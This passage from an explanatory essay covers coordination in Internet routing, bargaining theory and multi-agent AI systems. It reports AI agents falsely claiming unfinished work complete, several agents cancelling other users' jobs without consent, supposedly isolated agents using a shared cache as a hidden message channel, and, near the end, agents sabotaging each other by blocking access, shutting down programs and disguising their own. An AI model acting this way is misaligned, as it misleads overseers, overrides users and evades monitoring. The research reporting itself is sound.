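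But some contracts don't fit the pattern. Feamster and colleagues describe a case from 2001, when the provider PSINet ended its peering with another provider, AboveNet, and AboveNet's users could no longer reach PSINet's customers. AboveNet restored the connection by paying a third company, Verio, to carry traffic only to PSINet and its customers. This made AboveNet a customer of Verio, so to satisfy condition 1 Verio would have had to start preferring AboveNet's paths over any others, even for destinations the contract didn't cover.

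Feamster and colleagues also proved that networks can't have both complete freedom in choosing routes and guaranteed stability. If each network ranks paths independently and can hide any path from its neighbours, routing is guaranteed to settle essentially only when networks prefer shorter paths. The Internet works without a central record partly because its networks accept limits on their choices, and most would have stayed within those limits anyway.

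### The Telegram incident

All of this assumes that announcements are true. BGP itself doesn't check whether a network has any right to the addresses it announces.

On 16 June 2026 India's government ordered a temporary block on the messaging app Telegram, because fraudsters were using it to sell supposed copies of a medical entrance exam. Madory (2026), in *When Local Blocks Go Global*, reconstructed what happened next from routing data collected by the monitoring company Kentik. The Indian carrier Rcom announced some of Telegram's addresses as its own, apparently to attract the traffic and discard it. The announcements spread beyond India, and some users in other countries lost access to Telegram too.

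Rcom's false announcements began at 07:17 UTC. Telegram responded by announcing smaller blocks of the same addresses. Routers use the smallest block that contains the destination address, so the traffic returned to Telegram. At 16:14 Rcom began announcing the smaller blocks too, which diverted the traffic again until Rcom withdrew the announcements.

Madory believes Rcom meant to block Telegram only in India. Pakistan Telecom made the same mistake in 2008 when it tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and disrupted the site around the world. The Telegram incident did much less damage. For one block of addresses, only 1.6% of the networks that supply Kentik with routing data received the false path, probably because Telegram had registered its addresses in a newer system that lets other networks recognise false announcements.

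### A small central record

That system is the *Resource Public Key Infrastructure* (RPKI). Five regional registries allocate Internet addresses and issue certificates to the holders. A holder uses its certificate to sign a *Route Origin Authorisation* (ROA), a record of which network may announce a block of addresses. Other networks download these records and compare them with the announcements they receive. An announcement that contradicts the records is invalid, and a network can choose to drop it. If an address block has no record, networks normally accept the announcement.

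RPKI centralises only the right to announce addresses. Networks still choose their own paths and don't have to reveal their preferences or contracts.

Address holders have adopted it quickly. On 5 December 2026, 71% of the address blocks in the main routing table had a valid ROA, up from 58% a year earlier, according to the *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2025) from APNIC, the regional registry for Asia and the Pacific. China contributed to the rise. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that coverage there went from 4% to 81% in a few months after the country's national registry began publishing records for the big carriers.

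Fewer networks check the records. According to figures APNIC presented in early 2026, the rate at which networks drop invalid announcements is 26.6% worldwide, 61.3% in the North American registry's region and 13.2% in APNIC's own. Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond origin validation*, cite a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did no checking and only 12.3% had full protection. They blame mismatched incentives, since each network bears its own costs while everyone shares the benefits. But a few large carriers can protect many other networks by checking, and Kentik finds that invalid announcements rarely reach more than a third of the Internet. Madory argues that Rcom's false paths would have stayed in India if Rcom's transit provider and two other Indian networks had dropped them.

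A ROA can't show whether the rest of a path is genuine, or whether a network has broken condition 2 by announcing one provider's paths to another. A newer kind of record addresses the second problem by letting each network list its providers. Gao and Rexford proposed a similar registry in 2001, which stored only the relationships between networks because a computer can quickly check those for circles. Servillo and colleagues counted 1,314 of the newer records. They report an estimate that adoption by well-placed networks could cut the number of networks affected by such leaks by up to 96%.

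Routing can also fail on a large scale even when no network makes a false claim. In May 2025 a network in the Asia-Pacific region sent an announcement with a corrupted field. Some routers discarded the field, others passed it on, and routers from one manufacturer restarted their connections. Servillo and colleagues report more than 150,000 routing updates within ten seconds and interrupted connections at companies including Starlink and Disney. Independent networks can share a weakness if they use the same protocol and makes of router.

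### What the registries could do

Once networks follow a central record, whoever controls it can disconnect people. If a registry deletes a ROA, the holder usually loses protection but stays online, because most networks accept announcements that have no record. A false ROA is more dangerous. If it authorizes the wrong network to announce the addresses, or bars every network from announcing them, every network that checks the records will drop the real holder's announcements.

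An attacker demonstrated this on 3 January 2024 by logging in to Orange España's account at the European registry with a leaked password, "ripeadmin", and changing the company's records (Kentik, 2025). The changes made many of the company's announcements invalid, and its customers suffered an outage only because other networks were correctly dropping invalid announcements. More recently, a mistake in a new ROA for North Korea's four address blocks took the country offline.

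Neither outage involved a registry that wanted to punish anyone, but a government with power over a registry could order it to publish a false record, and networks abroad might enforce it automatically. This is a more serious power than Rcom had, because networks that check the records would reject Rcom's false announcement but accept a registry's false ROA. China's national registry published a large share of its country's records in a few months, which was good for security but also indicates how quickly a single institution can change them.

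The networks have a defence, since each decides for itself whether to use the records and can make exceptions. If a network were wrongly disconnected, the others could restore their connections to it one by one, although its users might be offline for hours or days while operators worked out what had happened.

### Bargaining when nobody knows what the other side wants

RPKI can establish who holds an address block, but it can't tell two networks what a connection between them is worth. They have to bargain over that, and each has a reason to misstate its position. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this causes some worthwhile deals to fail under any bargaining procedure. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

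- One seller has a single item, and one buyer wants it.
- Each knows what the item is worth to them, but knows only the range and probabilities of the other's value. The two values are independent, and every value within each range is possible.
- The ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a deal is worthwhile.
- Both want to maximise their average gain in money.
- Either can refuse to take part if they expect to lose by it.
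- Nobody else contributes money.

Under these conditions, if both parties act in their own interest, no procedure can ensure a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

Suppose one network could sell a connection to another. The seller's cost and the connection's value to the buyer are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. If the cost is $50 and the value is $70, a deal would create a gain of $20. But the seller might get a better price by overstating its cost, and the buyer by understating the value.

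An outsider could make honesty worthwhile by charging the buyer the seller's stated cost and paying the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither could then get a better price by lying. But the buyer would pay $50 and the seller would receive $70, so the outsider would have to contribute $20. Over many such meetings this subsidy would average $16.67, which is the entire gain from trade, and no smaller subsidy would be enough.

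Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure completes a deal only if the value exceeds the cost by at least $25. In one procedure that can achieve this, each side writes down a price, and they trade halfway between the two if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, a seller with cost *c* asks for ⅔*c* + 25, and a buyer with value *v* offers ⅔*v* + 8.33 whenever a deal is possible. If the cost is $50 and the value is $70, the seller asks for $58.33 and the buyer offers $55, so they lose a deal worth $20.

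To calculate the total loss, let the figures run from 0 to 1 instead of $0 to $100, and let *g* be the amount by which the value exceeds the cost. A gap of size *g* has probability density 1 − *g*, so the average gains are:

All worthwhile deals: ∫₀¹ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 1/6

Only deals with a gap of at least ¼: ∫¼¹ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 9/64

The best procedure therefore yields a gain of $14.06 per meeting, about 84% of the possible $16.67. It loses nearly 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the deals that would have produced the smallest gains.

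The result holds only under certain conditions. If everyone knew that the seller's cost was below $40 and the buyer's value above $60, both would always accept a fixed price of $50. Agents with the same owner can also avoid the problem, because the owner can instruct them to report their values truthfully. AI agents that bargain for different users can't rely on such an instruction, however skilled they are.

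A central record is subject to the same limit. The theorem covers every procedure, including one in which both sides report their values to a trusted coordinator that applies a published rule. If the seller chose to report a cost of $58.33, the record would show that amount, and everyone would have the same misleading figure. A record helps more when it contains facts that the parties can't misstate. If a meter showed that the connection cost $50, the seller could charge exactly that and let the buyer decide, and every worthwhile deal would go through. But the seller would make no profit, and might prefer to keep the meter reading private.

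## Coding agents that share one set of files

Coding agents working on one program for one company all have the same goal, a program that works. They have no motive to hide what they want, unlike agents that bargain for different owners, which may gain by doing so. They also share a record from the start, the *code base*, or the set of files that contain the program. If shared state alone could stop agents from getting in one another's way, it should do so here.

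### Twenty agents and one task list

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, ran hundreds of agents at once on a single project, a web browser written from scratch. Lin described the first results in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) and later gave a fuller account of the failed designs in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

In the first design, all the agents had equal status. One shared file listed the tasks and which agent was doing each. An agent was supposed to hold a lock while it read the file, claimed a task and updated the list.

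The agents kept the lock too long, forgot to release it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. Further instructions didn't help. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for it.

Cursor then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control, which rejects an update if the file has changed since the agent read it. Lin found this simpler and more robust, since no agent could block the others by forgetting to release a lock. But the agents chose small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks. They worked for long periods and made little progress on the browser.

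These two failures had different causes. The waiting came from the record's write rule, and a better rule reduced it. The agents neglected hard tasks because no agent was in charge of assigning them. The list could show that nobody had started on a difficult part of the browser, but that part could still stay on the list indefinitely. Counting collisions would not have revealed this neglect, because agents that avoid difficult work also tend to avoid collisions.

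### Planners and workers

Cursor next gave the agents different jobs. A planner wrote a plan, a lead agent called the executor handed out tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and nobody could change the plan partway through.

To make the system more flexible, Cursor merged the planner into the executor and dropped the judge. The executor now had to plan, research, assign tasks, check on workers, review and merge their code, and decide when the project was finished. It began to pause at random, do the coding itself, hand out only a few narrow tasks, and claim the work was complete when it wasn't. Lin concluded that the executor had too many jobs at once.

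The final design divides authority among several agents:

1. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code.
2. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which takes full responsibility for that part and can divide it further.
3. Each worker takes one task and completes it in its own copy of the code base, without contacting other workers.
4. The worker sends its planner a report on what it did, including any concerns and departures from the plan.

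This system ran for a week and reached about 1,000 *commits*, or saved sets of changes, per hour.

Cursor loosened control of the files even as it strengthened authority over the tasks. It had tried an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's changes, but hundreds of workers had to queue for it, so Cursor removed it and let workers resolve conflicts themselves. Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors and accepted a small, steady number of them. Under the old rule, one small mistake stopped the whole team, and many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way. Lin suggests that an agent could clean up a copy of the code before each release.

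A later version worked much faster, at up to 1,000 commits per second, and its planners began to conflict. Cursor reports that some planners didn't know about each other and built the same feature in different ways. This is a copy conflict, because the planners would have avoided it if they had shared the same information. In other cases, planners knew about each other but kept changing the same files back and forth. This conflict is harder to classify. Cursor blames "two pictures of reality", but planners with the same facts can still prefer different designs.

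Cursor stopped the duplicated features by changing its instructions. Planners now have to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two parts of the project they hand out settle the same question. To address the back-and-forth edits, Cursor added another shared record, a set of design documents where agents write their decisions. According to The Decoder, code that depends on a decision links to the document, which the system checks whenever it builds the program. A neutral agent resolves clashes between edits. The documents can end the back-and-forth even between planners that prefer different designs, as long as they accept what is already written.

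Cursor's accounts are good evidence that the early designs failed, but weaker evidence about why the final one worked, because Cursor did not compare the designs under the same conditions and adjusted its instructions along the way. Lin thought those instructions mattered more than the models or the system around them.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a counterexample, in which Carlini had 16 of Anthropic's Claude agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. For about $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could build the core of the Linux operating system. According to course slides from UT Austin, each agent had its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small file for it to a shared folder. Two agents therefore clashed only if they tried to claim the same task, whereas Cursor's agents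 had queued for one list. The agents also needed less direction than they might have on a browser, because they could check their results against an existing compiler.

### Assigned tasks and chosen tasks

Mieczkowski and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, using teams of one to five agents. All agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The teams wrote a mathematics library, analysed data or drew an image in code. Each project had twenty subtasks, with tests to check the results. In one condition the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, and in the other the agents chose their own and exchanged messages about them.

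The researchers also varied how many subtasks depended on earlier ones, because this limits what any team can gain. If a share *p* of the work can proceed in parallel, *Amdahl's law* gives the greatest possible speedup with *n* agents:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Five agents can work at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can be done in parallel, and at most 1.2 times as fast if only 20% can. The most parallel projects gained the most from larger teams, though on average they fell short of the limit.

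| Median result | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest member, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speed of 0.88 means the typical team that chose its own tasks was slower than a single agent. Its members edited the same file at the same time, overwrote files a teammate had finished, or started subtasks before the work they depended on was done. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without completing anything. The failed tests include failures that occurred before the program was finished, so they measure disruption more than the quality of the final program.

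Slow agents delayed their team less when agents chose their own tasks, because a fast agent could pick up work that a slow one hadn't reached. With fixed assignments, the other agents had to wait. The researchers had expected this weakness in assigned teams, but it wasted less time than the confusion in teams that chose their own tasks.

Both conditions used the same shared files, so the experiment compares two ways of assigning work, not a shared record with separate ones. It also didn't include a *coordinator*, a single agent that receives every party's request and decides for all of them. The researchers assigned the subtasks themselves, knowing all the dependencies between them, and this used none of the team's time. A real coordinator has to work out the assignments and can get them wrong, as Cursor's overloaded executor did, so its advantage would probably be smaller.

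Teams are also expensive. Providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model processes as a unit. In projects where most subtasks depended on earlier ones, teams with assigned work used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. When agents chose their own work, larger teams used more tokens without getting faster. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent in its software teams was lowest at about eight agents, although total use rose with every agent added.

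### When a coordinator helps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did test coordinators, comparing five arrangements on six sets of tasks with up to nine models, for a total of 260 combinations. Their "centralised" teams had a coordinator that divided the work and combined the results. In their "decentralised" teams, or *peer-to-peer teams*, each agent decided for itself and could message the others. "Centralised" here refers to authority, not to where the team stored its information.

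| Task | Success of one agent | Change with a coordinator | Change with a peer-to-peer team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% |

The changes are relative, so a fall of 50.3% in Minecraft means success dropped from 56.8% to 28.2%. Whether the agents had a coordinator or worked as peers mattered far less than the task. Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the item. The team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, though any one of them could have done both immediately,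 and it used up its budget on messages.

The two kinds of team solved 50.6% and 49.4% of the software bugs. Each model attempted only 20 bugs per arrangement, so this difference is too small to show that either is better. Both did slightly worse than a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked in isolation, 7.8-fold in peer-to-peer teams and 4.4-fold with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in each team's logs. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, error growth no longer predicted performance.

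The best-known practical rule from Kim and colleagues is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. Their coordinator talked to the customer, a second agent operated the database and a third advised on company policy. This team did worse than one agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other, with an average loss of 28 percentage points. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. Yang and Shi also point out that the statistical effect behind the rule is no longer significant under a stricter correction that Kim and colleagues applied.

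However, the coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent failed to carry out about three quarters of the coordinator's orders for changes exactly as written. The result therefore applies less to coordinators in general than to those that have authority but lack the information they need to use it.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the conflicting results on coordinators and peers: coordinators do best on structured software work with a clear test of success, and peers do best on open-ended exploration. The web research results fit this pattern, but the difference in bug fixing is too small to support or contradict it.

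### Overwrites that nobody notices

Good assignments reduce clashes over files, but agents still need to know when a file they relied on has changed. Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, first tested the simplest write rule, *last writer wins*, which accepts every change and keeps the latest. In all 20 trials, four agents wrote to the same item at once, and at least one agent's work disappeared without an error message. The rule makes this result unsurprising, but Khan notes that popular systems for building agent teams have no rules about which agent may write what.

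A less obvious error can occur when no two agents write to the same file. In Khan's example, four agents repair a program and share a description of its database:

1. Two agents read version 3 of the description, which specifies a database called PostgreSQL.
2. A third agent changes the description to a different database, SQLite, which creates version 4.
3. The first two agents finish their own files, a script and a set of tests, both written for PostgreSQL.

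A check on the script alone would find nothing wrong, because no other agent has changed it. A database avoids this problem by checking everything a transaction has read, but a language-model agent usually doesn't report what it has read.

Khan's system, S-Bus, makes the list automatically. Its server records every item an agent fetches and the version it received. When the agent submits a change, the server rejects it if any of those items has changed since, and the agent has to read the new version and try again. In a test on planning data systems, agents without this check based 590 of 639 changes on outdated information. With the check, the server accepted no such changes out of 638. PostgreSQL and Redis, two ordinary databases, protected equally well when they received the same information about reads.

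The server can only check which version an agent fetched. An agent may fetch version 4 but keep reasoning from version 3, which is still in its conversation history, and the server will accept the result. Retries also take time. When 32 agents competed to change one item, an agent had to allow for 28 attempts to have a 95% chance of success.

Saving everyone's work can even make the result worse. In another experiment, four agents edited a single item, such as an investment plan. With the check, all 90 final versions contained contradictions, compared with 77 of 90 without it. The check let more edits through, so one agent might set the share of stocks at 65% and the next at 60%. The exact figures are uncertain because a small language model judged the results, and Khan had not compared its judgements with people's. The explanation is still convincing, because the write rule could order the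 edits but not choose between them, and nobody had the authority to decide, as in Cursor's early designs.

A language model could merge the edits instead, but its decisions may be inconsistent. When Khan gave a model the same 45 pairs of conflicting edits twice, about two thirds of the merged texts differed substantially between the two attempts. Giving each agent its own item to write, with read-only access to the others, worked better. The judge found all 600 results coherent, with or without the check.

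### A shared store is also a channel

Agents that read one another's files are communicating, even if nobody meant them to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would do this without knowing that other agents existed. They took up the question after a July 2026 incident in which agents that were supposed to be isolated used a shared software cache as a message board.

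Each run had four agents and a store where they could save and read short entries. The instructions described the store as a place for an agent's own intermediate work. Two agents each had half of one problem, and the other two had unrelated problems. In one run, the first agent had to add the digits of 861298 and multiply the sum by a number called C_A, which it didn't have. The second had to add the digits of 659838 to get C_A and multiply it by the first agent's sum. Each saved its own sum, 34 and 39 respectively, found the other's in the store and submitted the correct answer, 1,326.

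Two researchers each built their own version of the experiment. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared a store, both got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. When each agent had a private store and the same instructions, there were no runs in which both got the right answer.

Telling agents to "check your workspace again before submitting" made most of the difference. Agents given this instruction read one another's entries in all 50 runs. Without it, they did so in only one run of 50, in both versions, because they looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, and didn't look again after their partner had written something.

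Some other models rarely or never coordinated, although they didn't ignore the information they found. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash saved nothing in 100 runs of the first version, so its partners had nothing to read. When the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand, the model solved the problem every time. A developer therefore can't count on agents staying separate just because their model doesn't seem to coordinate.

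The agents were probably keeping notes rather than trying to send messages, since GPT-6 Astra saved its results about as often when the store was private. But notes can still influence another agent, and they can be wrong. In the run with the digits, the two agents with unrelated problems both used the name "eighth_term", and the second overwrote the first's 52 with 77. The first agent noticed the mistake because it could solve its whole problem alone. The agents that shared a problem could not catch a mistake this way, because neither could check the other's half.

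This is why a shared record needs a log. These agents exchanged everything through the store, so someone who monitored only their direct messages would have seen nothing. A false result or a harmful instruction could spread the same way. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separate stores where sharing isn't intended, separate areas within the store where it is, and a log of who wrote each entry.

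The log should also record which agents read each file, because a list of changes can show who introduced an error but not which agents may have relied on it and need their work checked. Git, the program that many developers use to track changes to code, doesn't record reads. Khan's server does, because it uses those records to reject outdated work, so the same log can also be used to find work that an error may have affected.

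Accidents in such a log can look like secret cooperation. In one set of runs, agents read another agent's entry 76 times. In 61 of those cases, the agent was looking for something it had saved itself, under a common name such as "calc" or "temp" that another agent had since reused. A monitor that counted these accidents as cooperation would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

Cursor logged every message, action and command output with a timestamp so that its engineers could replay a session. The logs showed, for example, that many agents were simultaneously running the same command to restore files and interfering with one another, which would have been hard to see from any single agent's history.

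## Agents that serve different users or have opposed instructions

Unlike Cursor's coding agents, agents that serve different people may not share a goal. Each can follow its user's instructions faithfully while the group as a whole does badly. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested whether people who share something scarce do better with one agent for everyone or with an agent each. They used up to five models and 77 scenarios in four environments:

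- In 25 scenarios, researchers share an overnight budget of tokens.
- In three, programmers share the machines that test their code before a release.
- In 24, patients share a clinic's calendar, which is already full.
- In 25, groups order food, reserve a restaurant or book a trip together.

The study compared a coordinator that served all users with a peer-to-peer team that had one agent per user. It also tested a silent team, whose separate agents exchanged no messages. Most scenarios ran 20 times under each arrangement.

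### One budget, many users

In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs will provide evidence for an executive meeting on Monday. Viktor's ten are experiments for a paper, and the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's 40 are routine checks, and Rosa says her two can wait until Friday.

The jobs start by themselves within 25 minutes, so the budget drains even if an agent does nothing. Together they use about 320,000 tokens a minute, which exhausts the budget after a little over five hours. Most jobs need 15 hours, so if nobody intervenes, the tokens run out when the jobs are about a third done, and nobody gets anything. Stopping Omar's and Rosa's jobs early would leave enough tokens to finish all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's.

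The study scored each run by the value of the finished jobs, as a share of what the best possible plan would have achieved. These are the averages over the budget scenarios:

| Model | Coordinator | Peer-to-peer team | Silent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Messages closed only about 40% of the gap between the silent team and the coordinator for Opus 5, and a third of it for Sonnet 5.

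The more basic problem in larger teams was that most agents never acted on the jobs. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at least once in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen, or fewer than two agents per team. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Larger teams' low scores were associated with this inactivity, late starts, and especially tokens used on jobs that never finished. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for setting priorities, much as Cursor's equal agents had left the hard tasks to one another.

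### What the coordinator had that the teams lacked

Every arrangement used the same budget and the same dashboard, which showed each job, its owner, the tokens it had used and what remained. This shared record therefore can't explain why the coordinator did better. It was accurate about what was running, but it didn't show how much each job mattered, which an agent needed to know to set priorities. Users gave that information only to their own agents. The coordinator received all the requests at once and could act on them without persuading anybody.

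That gave it two advantages, information and authority, which other experiments help to separate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of information in which nothing was scarce and every agent wanted the right answer. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but facts known to only one agent should have led the group to the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right. So agents can fail to pool what they know even when they have no reason to hide it.

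The programmers' scenarios are more informative about authority. Each of four programmers wants a correction included in a release. In the hardest scenario, testing all four corrections takes 130 minutes on the only machine, and the deadline is in 105 minutes. The best plan drops the least important correction, but each programmer's agent has instructions to get that programmer's correction included.

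| Arrangement in the hardest scenario | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Peer-to-peer team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team told the release manager's priorities, no lead | 97% | 67% |
| The same, with the last correction dropped | 83% | 95% |

A lead with no guidance made things worse. Anthropic similarly found that naming one agent chief executive made little difference when groups of 10 to 80 agents built a game. A list of priorities helped the programmers' agents, even with nobody in charge that night. The list is also a shared record, but it worked because a person with authority over the release had already made the decision and written it down.

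The exact figures are uncertain because the arrangements with a priority list ran only about five times per scenario. Adding a lead to the Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities cut their result from 97% to 45%, which is hard to explain. Over all three scenarios, the gap between the coordinator and the ordinary team was smaller than in the budget environment, at 92% versus 81% for Opus 5 and 93% versus 78% for Sonnet 5.

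In the budget scenarios, by contrast, a lead helped every time, even one that could only give advice. When instructed to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight with a lead beat the coordinator. But the comparison wasn't equal. The researchers told every lead to put tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, but told the coordinator, "Do your best for everyone." A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have done just as well.

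### Where separate agents did better

At the clinic, an urgent patient needs an appointment before a deadline, which is possible only if somebody's routine visit is moved. An agent succeeds if it books the urgent patient in time and finds a new appointment for the person it moved. Each caller has a separate agent, so the teams have between 17 and 52 members.

In half the scenarios, the relevant facts arrive in different calls. Dennis Ashfold, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, phones to postpone next week's blood test. Just over an hour later, his daughter phones about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has put him on an antibiotic. His clinic wants a test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin, so he needs an appointment today. The agent that spoke to him won't know about the antibiotic unless it asks him about new medicines or the daughter's agent passes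 the information on.

| Model | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts in one call: team | Scattered facts: coordinator | Scattered facts: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

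For Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models, the coordinator's lead was small when each patient gave all the facts in one call and large when the facts were scattered. Its main advantage with these models was evidently that it had more information. Opus 5's teams trailed the coordinator by 12 to 14 points in both conditions. In 80% of the scattered cases that these teams missed, some agent had every relevant fact by the end, but none booked the patient in time. Most of those patients got an appointment on a later day because the agents were reluctant to move someone else's visit.

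Surprisingly, the silent teams matched or beat the teams that could send messages for four of the five models. With Opus 5, the silent teams succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the peer-to-peer team on the same runs. With Qwen3.8-max, the figures were 80.9% and 76.5%. Only GPT-5.6-terra did better with messages, by 3.2 points.

Silent agents at the clinic could still communicate by leaving notes in a patient's record, which every other agent could read. The next agent to deal with that patient will find the note, whereas the sender of a message has to know who needs it. The budget environment had no equivalent, and the silent teams collapsed there. A shared record can therefore be a good substitute for conversation when agents need to pass on facts. But it didn't fully replace the coordinator. When the facts were scattered, the silent teams did worse than the coordinator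 for every model except Qwen3.8-max.

Better instructions helped even more than the coordinator did. The researchers told the agents to look for a routine visit they could move before turning an urgent patient away, to act on what relatives told them, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Across all 24 scenarios, these instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% with the coordinator. The rate for Sonnet 5 teams rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% with the coordinator.

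The result shows that much of the original gap came from how the agents understood their job, which a clinic can fix without appointing a coordinator. It doesn't prove that separate agents are better at running a clinic, because the coordinator didn't receive these instructions. The original comparison may also have slightly favored the coordinator, because the researchers screened the scenarios to make sure that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time and didn't do the same for teams.

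Group orders had a different fault, which was that the agent placing the order could check out while messages were still waiting. In each scenario, one person makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the peer-to-peer teams did. Someone sent the request to the ordering agent in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but the agent had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of them.

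The researchers then reran the failed cases with different remedies:

| Share of failed cases that succeeded when rerun | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No checkout while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Giving one agent sole control of the checkout did not help, but blocking the order until the agent had read its messages helped a great deal. This rule restricts when an agent can write, much like optimistic concurrency control, and lets each user keep their own agent.

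### Cancelling other people's jobs

Any agent in the budget scenarios could cancel anyone's job, and a log recorded who had done it. Agents running the GPT and Qwen models stopped or paused other users' jobs without agreement or notice between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never. (Sonnet 5 judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's.)

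Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, which makes sense because the worst outcome was for everyone's jobs to keep running until the tokens ran out. Omar might even agree that Nadia's checks should have been given priority over his routine ones. He would still have good reason to object if he learned in the morning that Nadia's agent had cancelled his without telling him. A coordinator might cancel the same jobs, but it works for both users, while Nadia's agent would be deciding a dispute in which its own user had a stake.

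A stricter write rule could let only a job's owner cancel it. Nobody could then take over anyone else's work, but the group would depend on owners to stop their own jobs, and in large teams most agents did nothing. The total score isn't enough to decide which rule is better, because it doesn't account for whether people consented.

To measure fairness, Paliskara and colleagues used the *Jain index*. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the shares of what each of *n* users wanted that they actually got, the index is:

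*J* = (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)² / (*n* × (*x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ²))

With four users, the fairness index is 1 if they all do equally well and 0.25 if one gets everything. Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did. But a higher score doesn't always mean a fairer outcome. Suppose Nadia gets everything she wanted, Viktor gets 80% of the value of his experiments, and Omar and Rosa get nothing. The index is about 0.49, even though Omar and Rosa had both said their work could wait.

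Rosa had no reason to exaggerate in the experiment, but if she found that a coordinator always postponed the jobs of people who admitted they could wait, she might call her next job urgent. A coordinator that relies on users to report their own needs honestly has the same problem as the networks that bargain over a connection.

### Three languages for one program

Users can also have conflicting goals that dividing a budget would not reconcile. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment with three agents running the same Claude model, each on a separate virtual machine. A Python program ran on a fourth machine, and each agent had instructions to convert it to a different language, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Each model was tested in 120 four-hour runs.

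Conflict escalated with every model. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They blocked each other's access, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own. Anthropic says it saw this consistently but doesn't give an exact rate.

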